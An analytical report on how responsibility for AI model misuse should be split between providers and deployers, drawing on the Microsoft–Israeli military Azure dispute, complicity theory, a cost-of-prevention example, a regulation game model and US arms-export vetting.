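# Dividing Responsibility for Misuse Between AI Model Providers and Deployers

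## Who supplies, who directs, and how arms transfers compare

AI model providers supply a general capability and rarely decide how each customer uses it. The deployer, which may be a firm, a public agency or an army, chooses the task and the people it affects. When the task is wrongful, both have contributed to the harm, and law, contracts and company policy have to divide responsibility between them. Governments that allow arms exports have faced a similar problem for decades and have tried to solve it with licences, written promises and inspections.

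A dispute between Microsoft and the Israeli military shows how the problem arises. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid that use. In May, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an earlier review found no breach. After the report, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The evidence included the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

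Microsoft wrote in its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, that the evidence supported elements of The Guardian's reporting, but it did not declare a breach. Arab News reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* that initial findings had shown a violation by Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. On the AI's role, an Israeli intelligence officer had already told Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) of the Associated Press, in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, that the military used Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, which it then transcribed and translated. He was describing the military's general practice, not the subscriptions that Microsoft later disabled.

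### The parties

The names for the two main parties, provider and deployer, come from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that "develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into use "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is a "personal non-professional activity". Both definitions cover public authorities as well as companies. In the Azure dispute, Microsoft was in the provider's position, and the defence ministry was the deployer because it chose whose calls to process.

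Some lawyers use "deployer" differently from the Act. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reserve it for the firm in the middle that adapts a developer's model to a narrower job, and they call the Act's deployer the "user". The Act uses "downstream provider" for a firm that builds someone else's model into a system and supplies the result.

Many AI supply chains have several firms in the middle. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes the company that trains the base model from fine-tuners, who train it further for a particular field, and integrators, who embed it in a finished product such as a hiring tool. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also counts the cloud platform and the service that runs the model and answers requests. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) rests on the principle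 that each component should have exactly one accountable party. This principle is hard to apply because one company often fills several roles, and the AI Act attaches different legal duties to each.

"End user" means different things in the arms trade and in software. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) follows United Nations guidance in defining it as the "ultimate recipient of an international arms transfer". This is typically an army or a police force, which corresponds to the deployer of an AI system. In software, the end user is usually the person who operates the program, who may be the deployer's employee or a member of the public using the deployer's app.

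Misuse is deliberate use of a model for a purpose that the law or the conditions of supply forbid. It differs from malfunction, which one Israeli officer described when he told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. A model that correctly translates unlawfully intercepted calls is working as built but is being misused. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader because it covers any use outside the provider's stated purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, including honest mistakes.

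### Four forms of supply

What a provider can do about misuse depends largely on where the model runs.

With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the provider can keep logs, refuse requests or close accounts. OpenAI has used these powers against state-linked users. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes its bans on accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities, whose users had sought help with surveillance-related planning and with research on critics. In February 2026, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the company banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had tried to use ChatGPT to discredit Japan's prime minister and to polish status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". OpenAI could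 describe those reports because their text had passed through its service.

When a model is sold through a cloud partner or reseller, a second company stands between the developer and the customer. Mednick and colleagues found that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, while OpenAI said that it had no partnership with the military. The developer's usage policy may still formally apply, but the partner holds the account and runs the service, so the developer depends on the information the partner collects and shares. The partner may also have promised not to look at customers' content. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not open such content in this type of investigation, and its reviewers instead used financial statements, internal documents and messages. Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from seeing more, even if it had the technical means, but it could still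 turn off the subscriptions.

Customers with secrets to protect may want to run a copy of the model on their own servers, inside a closed network that may have no outside connection. In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. The statement concerned software in general, but a model's provider likewise cannot see how the model is used on a disconnected machine. The provider can still refuse updates, support or renewal, but these contractual measures take effect slowly.

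Open weights are model files that the provider publishes for anyone to download and run. The provider gives up direct control over how they are used, and Teichmann cites this to explain why the AI Act sets lighter duties for open models. A licence can forbid particular uses, but the provider has no list of the people who hold the file.

Providers also train models to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the model however it is supplied. But when the model runs on a customer's own machine, the provider does not see refusals and will not notice if someone retrains the model to stop refusing. The table excludes trained refusals and shows what the model's developer can do once a customer has access.

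| Form of supply | See use | Block a request | Withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, direct from the provider | Yes, within its privacy commitments | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud partner or reseller | Only what the partner collects and shares | Through the partner | Through the partner |
| Installed in the customer's closed network | No, unless the customer hands over logs | No | Not remotely; the provider can stop updates and renewals |
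| Open weights (none of these) | No | No | No |

One customer can draw on several forms at once. Microsoft sold the Israeli ministry both software and cloud services, and the ministry also had contracts with other cloud companies. Microsoft's reviews covered only what happened on its own cloud.

### How an arms transfer works

A company that sells weapons abroad normally needs an export licence from its own government. Governments also sell directly. Under the US Foreign Military Sales programme, Washington negotiates the agreement with the foreign government, and its decision to sell takes the place of a licence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined transfers between governments in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Domit and colleagues describe the wider international practice. Countries differ in the details, but the usual order is this:

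1. Application. The exporter asks its government for permission and submits papers about the buyer. A state buyer issues an end-user certificate, which a senior official normally signs. A private buyer writes an end-user statement, which its own government is expected to certify. The papers should name the exporter, the end user, the goods, their quantity, the country of final destination and the intended use.
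2. Vetting. Officials first authenticate the papers, checking the signature, the stamp and the signatory for forgery. They then verify the contents, which means finding out whether the information is true and the stated use believable. A thorough assessment compares the papers with sanctions lists, other governments' information and open sources.
3. Licence. The exporting government approves or refuses. EU member states may approve only on "reliable prior knowledge of end use" in the destination country.
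4. End-use assurance. The buyer promises in writing to use the goods only as declared. It may also promise never to re-export them, or to do so only with the exporting state's written consent. The promise often sits in the end-user certificate itself, in which case the buyer gives it before the licence. In American government sales it forms part of the letter of offer and acceptance, or of a standing agreement between the two countries.
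5. Delivery. The goods change hands, and a delivery verification certificate can confirm that they reached the right place.
6. Later checks. International guidelines treat these as optional, or as worth considering for sensitive goods and destinations, though more exporting states now write them into their agreements. American officials posted abroad must make at least one routine check each quarter. For weapons under enhanced monitoring they also assess storage security and count the items by serial number every year.
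7. Response to a breach. In the United States the State Department gathers the facts, decides whether a violation took place and chooses a response, a task that GAO found it performing inconsistently. It must tell Congress about any substantial violation that may have occurred and any unauthorised transfer that did. A substantial violation can bar the buyer from further transfers until the President determines that it has ended and accepts assurances that it will not recur.

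US law sorts breaches by what went wrong. A purpose violation is the use of an item for an unauthorised end. *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle*, by Project Ploughshares, gives the example of arms that a state receives exclusively for training and then uses in security operations. This counts as diversion under the Arms Trade Treaty, even though the weapons never leave the army that received them. Purpose violations are hard to establish when the terms are vague. GAO describes a report that a foreign partner might be using an American-supplied aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided that no violation had occurred because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use.

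A transfer violation occurs when a recipient passes an item to someone the supplier did not authorise. In one case that fits this description, a US embassy reported that an unauthorised non-state actor was using American-supplied vehicles, and the State Department confirmed a violation. A security violation occurs when a recipient fails to keep the item safe as agreed. The department confirmed one after a partner moved American-supplied fighter jets to bases the US had not approved and flew them from there.

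Each of these violations has a counterpart in AI. Running a supplied model on data from mass surveillance, against the provider's terms, is a purpose violation. Reselling access to a banned customer is a transfer violation. Leaving account credentials or model files where a thief can take them is a security violation.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Arms exporters and AI providers have the most influence before they hand anything over. Afterwards somebody else chooses the target, so both rely on written promises, and both find it much easier to check possession than use. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can confirm that a missile is still in storage, but cannot tell from the list whether the army fired the missing ones at lawful targets. Similarly, Covington's lawyers could learn from Microsoft's business records how much storage the ministry had used, but not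 what was in it. In both fields, outsiders supplied some of the missing information. Smith credited The Guardian with sources whose information Microsoft could not access, and the US Defense Department's list of possible arms violations includes 12 that officials learned of from news or social media.

The comparison with arms transfers fails because model weights can be copied. If an officer sells a missile, the inventory is one short, and the serial number identifies the missile wherever it turns up. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a count of installed copies would not reveal the theft, and the stolen file can be duplicated thousands of times at almost no cost. Inventory checks are a large part of arms monitoring, but they would be of very little use to an AI provider.

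An AI provider that hosts its model can cut off a customer who is already using it. Arms exporters lack this power, and the American bar on further transfers leaves the weapons already delivered in the buyer's hands. But cutting off a customer may not end the misuse. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the Israeli ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The provider can also cut off access only while the model runs on computers that it or its partner controls. Once a customer has its own copy, the provider is in no better position than an arms exporter, and in a worse one because the copy is easy to duplicate.

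General-purpose models also have far more legitimate uses than a missile does. A travel agency and an intelligence unit could send the same translation request, and the provider may not be able to tell from the request which one sent it. Vehicles and aircraft are a closer comparison than munitions, and the disputed aircraft shows how much depends on the wording of the sale in such cases. Arms suppliers also have fewer customers. The US government has supplied more than 100 foreign partners and has diplomats in place to deal with them, while a public chatbot accepts sign-ups from strangers.

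The last difference is who decides whom to supply. An arms maker's government can forbid a sale the maker wants, draw on its own intelligence about the buyer and demand a promise from another state. An AI provider mostly makes the decision itself. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith told employees; like any company, it chooses what to offer its customers. A provider can therefore turn a customer away without asking permission, but there is often no outside authority to stop a sale it wants to make. A customer that breaks its word to the provider risks losing a supplier it may be able to replace.

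## Deciding who should answer: knowledge, control and the cost of prevention

Anyone dividing responsibility for a model's misuse can look at what each party knew or should have known, what it could control, how much it contributed, what it gained, and how much money or effort it would have needed to prevent the harm. These criteria often point to different parties, as an invented case illustrates.

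Suppose an interior ministry buys hosted access to a speech model that transcribes and translates phone calls. It tells the provider the model is for emergency calls, and the contract forbids surveillance of journalists. A human rights group has already published a report on the ministry's intelligence unit tapping journalists' phones, but nobody at the provider reads it before the sale in January. In April the unit starts feeding tapped calls into the model. In May the police use a transcript to find a reporter's source, whom they beat. The provider bills by the minute, so its records show that the ministry's audio has grown tenfold, but no one asks why. In July a newspaper sends the provider its evidence. The provider leaves the account open while it considers what to do, and in August the police beat another source.

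Under every theory discussed below, the ministry is responsible for both beatings because it picked the targets and its police beat them. The theories differ on the provider's responsibility.

### What the provider knew

The provider did not know about the surveillance in May, but it did by August. Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that anyone who knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong is complicit in it, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in the act. On this view, the provider is complicit in the August beating even if everyone who worked there was appalled by the surveillance.

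May is harder to judge. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, it is enough that the contributor should have known it was contributing to a harm. The human rights report was public, and a company selling call transcription to an interior ministry had an obvious reason to look for it. If only actual knowledge counted, a provider would do best never to look into its customers. A "should have known" standard removes that incentive, but it also lets people decide with hindsight what a busy sales team ought to have noticed.

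International lawyers disagree about the same point when one state helps another. The main rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. A state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" (quoted in Nolte and Aust), and if the act would also have been wrongful for the helper to commit. The question arises, for example, for states that opened their airspace for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and states accused of assisting American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan (Moynihan 2016).

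The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary also requires the helper to intend that the wrongful act take place, as the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* explains. Under this reading, a supplier that wants only the money could escape responsibility even if it knew exactly what its customer was doing. The help need not be essential, as long as it contributed significantly to the act. By contrast, under the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), which are academic principles and not a treaty, a helper has the required knowledge if it "knew or should have known" the circumstances. National courts are also divided, with some accepting knowledge and others requiring purpose.

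The Arms Trade Treaty applies earlier, when a state decides whether to authorise an export. Article 6 prohibits the export if the state knows at that moment that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or specified war crimes, including attacks on civilians. Article 7 covers exports that Article 6 does not prohibit, and it applies even if the state knows of no plan to misuse the arms. The state must assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, among other harms, so it cannot defend an export by saying that it did not inquire. It must also consider measures that would reduce the risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

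None of these rules applies directly to a company selling a speech model. The table treats the provider as a state and the model as a weapon to show how much the result depends on the standard.

| Rule | Knowledge or intention required | May beating | August beating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16, text alone | Knowledge of the circumstances | Provider not responsible | Responsible |
| Article 16 with its commentary | Knowledge, and intention that the act take place | Not responsible | Responsible only if it meant to help |
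| *Guiding Principles* | Knew or should have known | Probably responsible | Responsible |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | Knowledge, when authorising, of use in listed atrocities | No breach | No breach, since the evidence came after the sale |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | None of actual misuse; a duty to assess what could happen | Breach if the provider made no assessment, or found an overriding risk and sold anyway | As for May |

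The treaty's main duties apply when a state authorises a supply. If the state learns something new afterwards, the treaty only encourages it to reassess. This makes sense for goods that leave the supplier's hands once, but the provider of a hosted model serves every request separately. The provider is in effect authorising the supply each day, and by August it already had the newspaper's evidence when it did so.

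### How much it contributed and what it could control

Philosophers disagree about whether a helper has to make a difference to the outcome to be complicit. Gardner (2007) argued in *Complicity and Causality* that it is necessary. In his view, principals, who commit the wrong themselves, change what happens directly, and accomplices change it through them. Help that has no effect on the principal is only a failed attempt to help, which may still be wrong but is not complicity.

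Kutz (2007) replied in *Causeless complicity* that help is often superfluous. Someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools is an accomplice even if the burglar's own tools work, because the spare set could have contributed. Kutz had in mind the US government lawyers whose memoranda after 2001 gave legal cover for abusive interrogations. Many of the abuses would probably have happened without the memoranda, and he wanted a theory under which the lawyers could still be held responsible for their part.

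Suppose the ministry also pays another vendor for a backup transcription service, which it never uses. On Gardner's view, the backup vendor is not complicit in the beatings. On Kutz's view it could be, but only if it had the right state of mind. The complicity principle from his earlier work, reproduced in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, holds people accountable when they "intentionally participate" in a wrong, "independently of the actual difference" they make, so it requires intention but not causation. Lepora and Goodin instead rely on a contribution that is at least potentially causal, and they don't require a shared purpose. Their theory therefore applies much more easily than Kutz's to an ordinary commercial provider, which wants its fee and is indifferent to the surveillance.

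Contribution also comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* considers, among other factors, how essential the help was, how close it came to the harm, whether the helper could reverse it, and whether the helper made the plan or went along with it. In the invented case, the ministry could have hired human translators, so the model was useful but not essential, and the police still had to act on the transcript. The provider would have contributed more if its engineers had tuned the model to the tapped recordings. The same summary classes consultants who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime as co-principals, who commit the wrong jointly. It treats a researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm as a contributor who may deserve no blame.

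Control matters because knowledge is little use to a party that cannot act on it. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that accountability is coherent only when one party has knowledge and control at the same time. In May the provider had control of the account but no knowledge of the misuse, and in August it had both. If the ministry had instead downloaded an open-weights model, the newspaper's letter would have given the provider knowledge without control, and the provider could fairly answer only for the original release.

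In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, the political philosopher James Christensen explains why this difference matters morally by comparing three ways of supporting a rebel group. A state that sends troops or jets can bring them home if the rebels start killing civilians, but a state that sends guns cannot withdraw its support, because the guns keep working for whoever holds them. Christensen imagines a future in which a supplier could destroy its weapons remotely, ending its support at once. Providers of hosted models already have something close to that power. They can therefore justify supplying some customers whom an arms exporter should refuse, but they take on a continuing duty to stop supplying them when the facts change.

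### What each party gained

Gain is the weakest of the criteria. The provider would have earned the same fee per minute from emergency calls, and an employee who did the ministry's surveillance out of loyalty, for no extra pay, would be no less to blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* does not treat profit as a separate factor in determining blame. Gardner accepts that a company may do wrong by profiting from someone else's wrong, as when multinationals take advantage of infrastructure built by slaves, but he distinguishes this from helping to bring that wrong about.

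The provider's income matters in two narrower ways. The tenfold rise in billing was a sign that something had changed, so it bears on what the provider should have known. The provider also has a poor claim to keep its profits from the surveillance, whether or not it was at fault.

### Whether one party's guilt reduces the other's

The best argument for leaving responsibility with the deployer starts with the deployer's free choice. Gardner points out that some acts cannot be done through another person. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death, but only the hitman is the killer. The same is true of torture. In the invented case, only the police beat the source, however much the provider helped. Calling the provider the attacker would treat the ministry as if it were not a responsible agent.

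Christensen criticises many arms sales, but he offers another argument in the supplier's favour. He argues that states need weapons to fulfil their duty to protect their citizens, so weapons have a legitimate function and some trade in them is permissible. His later article, *Arming the Outlaws* (2019), examines the argument that even outlaw states can have legitimate security interests. The interior ministry also has a legitimate interest, because people in its country need someone to answer their emergency calls.

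Neither argument shows that the supplier owes nothing. Gardner holds that people answer directly for their own acts, which include helping others, so the person who hired the hitman is an accomplice to a killing, though not a killer. Christensen holds that a state which arms a regime that kills and injures its own citizens is complicit in the regime's crimes because it facilitates them. The weapons give security forces the means of violence, strengthen the regime against dissidents, and strengthen it against foreign states that might intervene. Supplying them also shows that cooperation does not depend on respect for basic rights. A speech model can have the first two effects, because it lets the unit search far more calls than its staff could listen to. Christensen's argument is about regimes with a known record of abuse, so it supports holding the provider responsible for selling to this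 ministry without looking at its record. It does not make suppliers answerable for every customer that later does wrong.

Some theories would have both parties answer in full. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's own summary of their book, people who jointly commit a wrong each bear full responsibility for the outcome. Accomplices deserve varying amounts of blame, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* presents as a formula:

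blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew the conduct was wrong. The sum can rank cases but not measure blame, because its quantities have no units. It shows why a supplier can deserve blame without sharing the principal's purpose, and why one that acted under complete coercion deserves none. No term depends on how much blame the principal deserves, so blaming the provider more does not reduce the ministry's blame.

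Criminal law can go further. Kutz notes that British and American law treats someone found to be an accomplice as if they had committed the crime. Under Article 16, by contrast, the helper's responsibility is secondary. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Aiding and Assisting*, which summarises Moynihan's paper, notes that the assisting state owes a lesser remedy than the state it assisted.

Separating blame from compensation resolves much of this disagreement. The provider and the ministry can each be fully to blame for what they did, and the provider's inaction in August does not make the ministry any less guilty. Compensation is closer to a fixed sum, because the injured source should recover his medical costs only once. A court can let him collect the whole sum from either party and leave the two to settle their shares.

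### The plea that another vendor would have sold

Suppliers often say that refusing a sale would have been pointless because the customer would have gone elsewhere. Buyers can use the same argument to pressure a supplier, as the Pentagon did when it remarked that other vendors were available. The strongest version also gives a reason to make the sale. Christensen describes how defenders of arms sales argue that a liberal state may have some influence over its customer, and that each sale it makes takes revenue from a less scrupulous exporter. A careful AI provider could similarly argue that the ministry is better off with a supplier that filters requests and keeps logs than with one that does neither.

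Gardner replies that even if an arms dealer's withdrawal would make no difference to the number of arms sold, the dealer must still justify his own sales. The sales he kept his competitors from making do not cancel out his own. He can cite them in his defense only if preventing them was his reason for selling. The usual arms dealer sells for money, so he cannot use this defense.

This gives a test for the speech model's provider. If it sold to the ministry to keep out a vendor with no safeguards, it should have records of that reasoning and should have enforced its own safeguards. If it saw a tenfold jump in audio and asked no questions, its claim that it took the contract to keep journalists safe is hard to believe.

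Christensen also challenges the facts. An extra seller increases competition, which lowers the price and lets the regime buy more. The seller may also offer something better than its rivals can. And a state that sells cannot persuade others to refuse, or credibly penalise those who don't. He admits that lower prices also have a benefit, since they reduce what oppressive exporters earn. How well these replies apply to AI depends on the market. The point about quality is strong when one provider's model transcribes a local dialect far better than any other, and weak when a comparable model is free to download.

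*Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, a later essay by Christensen, accepts for the sake of argument that a sale makes no material difference. An exporter that would sell regardless of the consequences still shows a callous disregard for the victims. Even one that sells only when the sale is unlikely to make a difference can reasonably look callous to them, because they see only that someone has sold their oppressor its tools. Offers and invitations to arms fairs add further insults, and a state cannot defend these by saying that another would have taken its place, since several can court the same tyrant at once. This argument is less persuasive for a general-purpose model. Nobody could reasonably take offence at a ministry's account for emergency calls, although they could if the account were kept open after July.

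How easily a supplier could be replaced still matters to how much it contributed. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* counts help as essential only if the wrong could not have happened without it in any suitably similar situation. A supplier with close competitors fails that test, so it deserves less blame than a sole supplier would, but it has contributed.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

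Gardner thinks that everyone has reason to prevent wrongdoing, including other people's, but that people should usually concentrate on their own conduct because they can control it better. Economists similarly argue that the law should place the burden of accidents on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, include "preventive capacity" among their grounds for allocating responsibility for AI, though they keep primary responsibility with the regulated user. They are concerned with AI systems that act unexpectedly, but the criterion also applies to misuse.

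Suppose misuse would cost its victims 1,000,000 and has a 5% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 50,000. The provider can install a filter for 10,000, which cuts the chance by 40%. The deployer can run its own checks for 8,000, which cut it by 60%. If both act, the checks stop 60% of the misuse the filter lets through, so the chance falls to 1.2%.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of misuse | Total cost | Total cost if the deployer is the wrongdoer |
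|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Provider's filter | 10,000 | 3% | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Deployer's checks | 8,000 | 2% | 28,000 | 58,000 |
| Both | 18,000 | 1.2% | 30,000 | 48,000 |

The total cost is lowest, at 28,000, when only the deployer acts. Once the deployer's checks are in place, the filter would prevent a further 8,000 of expected loss but cost 10,000. If misuse cost more than 1,250,000, or the filter cost less than 8,000, it would be best for both to act. The cost of the filter should also include the value lost when it blocks legitimate requests by mistake.

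The last column shows what changes when the deployer is itself the wrongdoer. In the invented case, if an officer on the emergency desk secretly transcribes his former wife's calls, the ministry has been careless, and a simple audit of its staff's requests would probably catch him. If the minister ordered the surveillance, the people running the audit would be the ones it should catch, so the checks do nothing and the filter alone is the best option at 40,000. The most useful duty then falls on the provider, even though the ministry is now far more to blame. Deciding who should take precautions therefore has to be kept separate from deciding who did wrong.

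Careless and malicious deployers also respond differently to liability. A careless deployer that has to pay for the harm will spend 8,000 on checks to avoid an expected loss of 30,000. A malicious one wants the result, and if it is a government it may be immune from suit, so liability may do little to deter it. The provider's share of the liability then matters a great deal. The filter costs 10,000. If the provider has to pay for the whole loss, the filter saves it 20,000 and is well worth buying. If it has to pay for only half, the filter saves it 10,000, so it has no financial reason to buy it. Fixed shares that add up to 100% can therefore leave the only party able to prevent the harm with too little incentive to do so.

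Providers often cannot tell honest deployers from wrongdoers, so a filter has to cover both. Suppose every honest deployer carries out its checks and the filter costs 10,000 per customer. With the figures above, the filter is worth its cost once more than one customer in six is a wrongdoer. But a customer that set out to misuse the model would have a much higher than 5% chance of doing so. If that chance were 50%, the filter would be worth its cost with only about one such customer in a hundred.

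A wrongdoer blocked by a filter may switch to another vendor. The filter pays for itself only if it cuts the overall chance of misuse by at least 20%, and it only just breaks even if half of the misuse it blocks reappears elsewhere. The availability of other vendors is therefore a good reason to doubt how much one provider's precautions achieve, and a reason to impose the same precautions on all vendors.

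### How a duty on one party changes what the other does

These calculations take the 5% risk as given. In practice it depends partly on how safe the provider made the model, and a provider that expects its customers to take precautions may take fewer of its own. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this problem with a formal model. One player, the generalist, builds a general-purpose model. The other, the specialist, adapts it for a particular field. The specialist may be a firm in the middle of the supply chain or a deployer that adapts the model for itself. The simplest version measures only safety, and it runs in this order:

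1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies bargain over the revenue. The generalist will receive a share δ and the specialist the rest.
3. The generalist builds the model to a safety level β₀, which costs it c₀β₀². Because of the square, each further improvement costs more than the last.
4. The specialist raises safety to β₁, which costs it c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
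5. The finished product earns rβ₁, so a safer product earns more. If either company has pulled out, both get nothing.

The generalist's profit is therefore δrβ₁ − c₀β₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The specialist moves last, so its choice is solved first. With no regulation, it adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁ to whatever safety level the generalist supplies. The generalist anticipates this and supplies δr/2c₀. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

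Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. The product is already safer than that, but the rule means the generalist can stop supplying any safety, because the specialist must then reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The generalist loses a little revenue and saves the whole cost of its safety work. The specialist loses almost all its profit but stays in the market because it still makes some.

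| Minimum levels, with revenue split equally | Generalist's level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A drop of 0.01 is small, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one near the bottom of that range would reduce it by almost a quarter. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain knowing that the 0.49 rule would apply, safety still ended at 0.49. The generalist took about 88% of the revenue and supplied half of the safety, and the specialist made no profit. Laufer and colleagues also prove that whenever both companies receive some revenue and costs take this squared form, some minimum just below the unregulated level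 will reduce safety if it applies only to the specialist. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety.

The last row of the table shows the more hopeful result: with suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. The companies could not have reached this outcome through promises alone. If the generalist voluntarily supplied 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, which would raise its own profit to 0.3125 and cut the generalist's to 0.125. The generalist foresees this and supplies less. Regulation makes each company's promise credible to the other. The researchers also solved nearly 50,000 numerical examples in which the companies chose performance as well as safety, and found both effects again.

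In the prevention example, giving the whole duty to the deployer could therefore be a mistake, even though its checks are the cheapest option. Relying on the deployer's checks alone costs 2,000 less in total than having both parties act, but that saving would disappear if the provider responded by cutting back its own safety work and the underlying risk rose from 5% to 5.5%.

The model is theoretical and has not been fitted to data from real companies. It assumes that both sides obey the rules if they stay in the market, that customers pay more for safety, and that the specialist can add to the generalist's safety work but never undo it. These assumptions suit a careless deployer, or an honest one trying to save money, but not a ministry that wants to spy on journalists, which would ignore the required minimum and might remove any safeguards it could reach. A rule aimed only at deployers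 would work worst in that case, because the provider might do less safety work, expecting the ministry to make checks it never intended to make.

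## Vetting customers before granting access

A provider can first try to prevent misuse when a customer applies for access. It can try to find out who the applicant is, who controls it, what it has done before and whether its stated purpose is believable. The US government has checked the same things about arms buyers for decades, and some of its results are public.

### How the State Department checks arms buyers

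In the United States, the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls licenses private arms sales. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), a company registers with the directorate and files an application. Officials ask the State Department's regional and policy bureaus whether the sale fits US foreign policy, and they may refer it to the Defense Department for a technical and security review. They then approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it for correction or deny it. The directorate licensed sales worth $226.8 billion in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

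An official reading a licence application in Washington cannot tell whether a trading company abroad really ordered the goods, so the directorate has American embassy staff check through a programme called Blue Lantern. The programme relies on an internal watch list, which includes parties that need a closer look and parties under restrictions. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarising the department's annual report, puts the list at about 295,000 entries in fiscal 2025, up from about 241,000 the year before. Officials use the list to flag names on licence applications, and they reviewed 173,514 matches in fiscal 2025.

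Most matches do not lead to a check. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, the directorate may pick a case to check because of a match, because its analysts see warning signs in the buyer, the goods, the country or the shipping arrangements, or because another office refers it. The directorate then sends a cable to the US embassy in the buyer's country. Embassy staff write to the host government or the company. The directorate recommends that they also visit the site, particularly if the company is new. After the staff report back, the directorate closes the case as favourable or unfavourable.

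Embassy staff check different things at different stages. Before a licence is issued, they confirm the identity of an unfamiliar buyer, compare the deal with the application and ask whether the named end user ordered the goods. Checks between licence and shipment are rare and follow new information about an approved sale. After shipment, staff ask whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is complying with the licence. If a pre-licence check goes badly, the directorate can deny the application, add conditions or send it back. If a later check goes badly, it can suspend or revoke the licence. It also updates the watch list so that officials notice the next application from the same party.

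The table combines GAO's figures for fiscal 2021 with those that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported for the two most recent years.

| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Closed as unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 (30%) |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 (36%) |
| 2025 | More than 390 | More than 350 | 27% |

The 2025 checks covered 82 countries. The most common cause of an unfavourable result was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. Adverse information about the foreign party, or doubts about its reliability, accounted for 29. Officials could not confirm the order or receipt of goods in 20 cases or the party's existence in 9, and they found a lack of secure storage in 5. These causes add up to 118, but 27% of just over 350 cases is only about 95, so either some cases had more than one cause or one of the figures is wrong. The causes listed for 2024 add up to only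 107, although there were 123 unfavourable cases.

Only a small share of arms sales get such a check. The directorate made 281 checks in fiscal 2021, equal to about 1.5% of the 19,125 licences and other authorisations it handled. If it handled a similar number of authorisations in fiscal 2025, its checks that year covered about 2% of them.

Officials choose cases that already look suspicious, so the share of bad customers among all buyers is probably much lower than 27%, though nobody can calculate it from these cases. The unfavourable rate fell between 2024 and 2025 while the number of new checks rose by about a third, but it is unclear whether buyers behaved better or officials checked less suspicious ones. An unfavourable result also does not prove a violation. GAO counted 4,361 checks between fiscal 2013 and 2021, and the programme referred only 85 unfavourable results to the directorate's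 compliance office.

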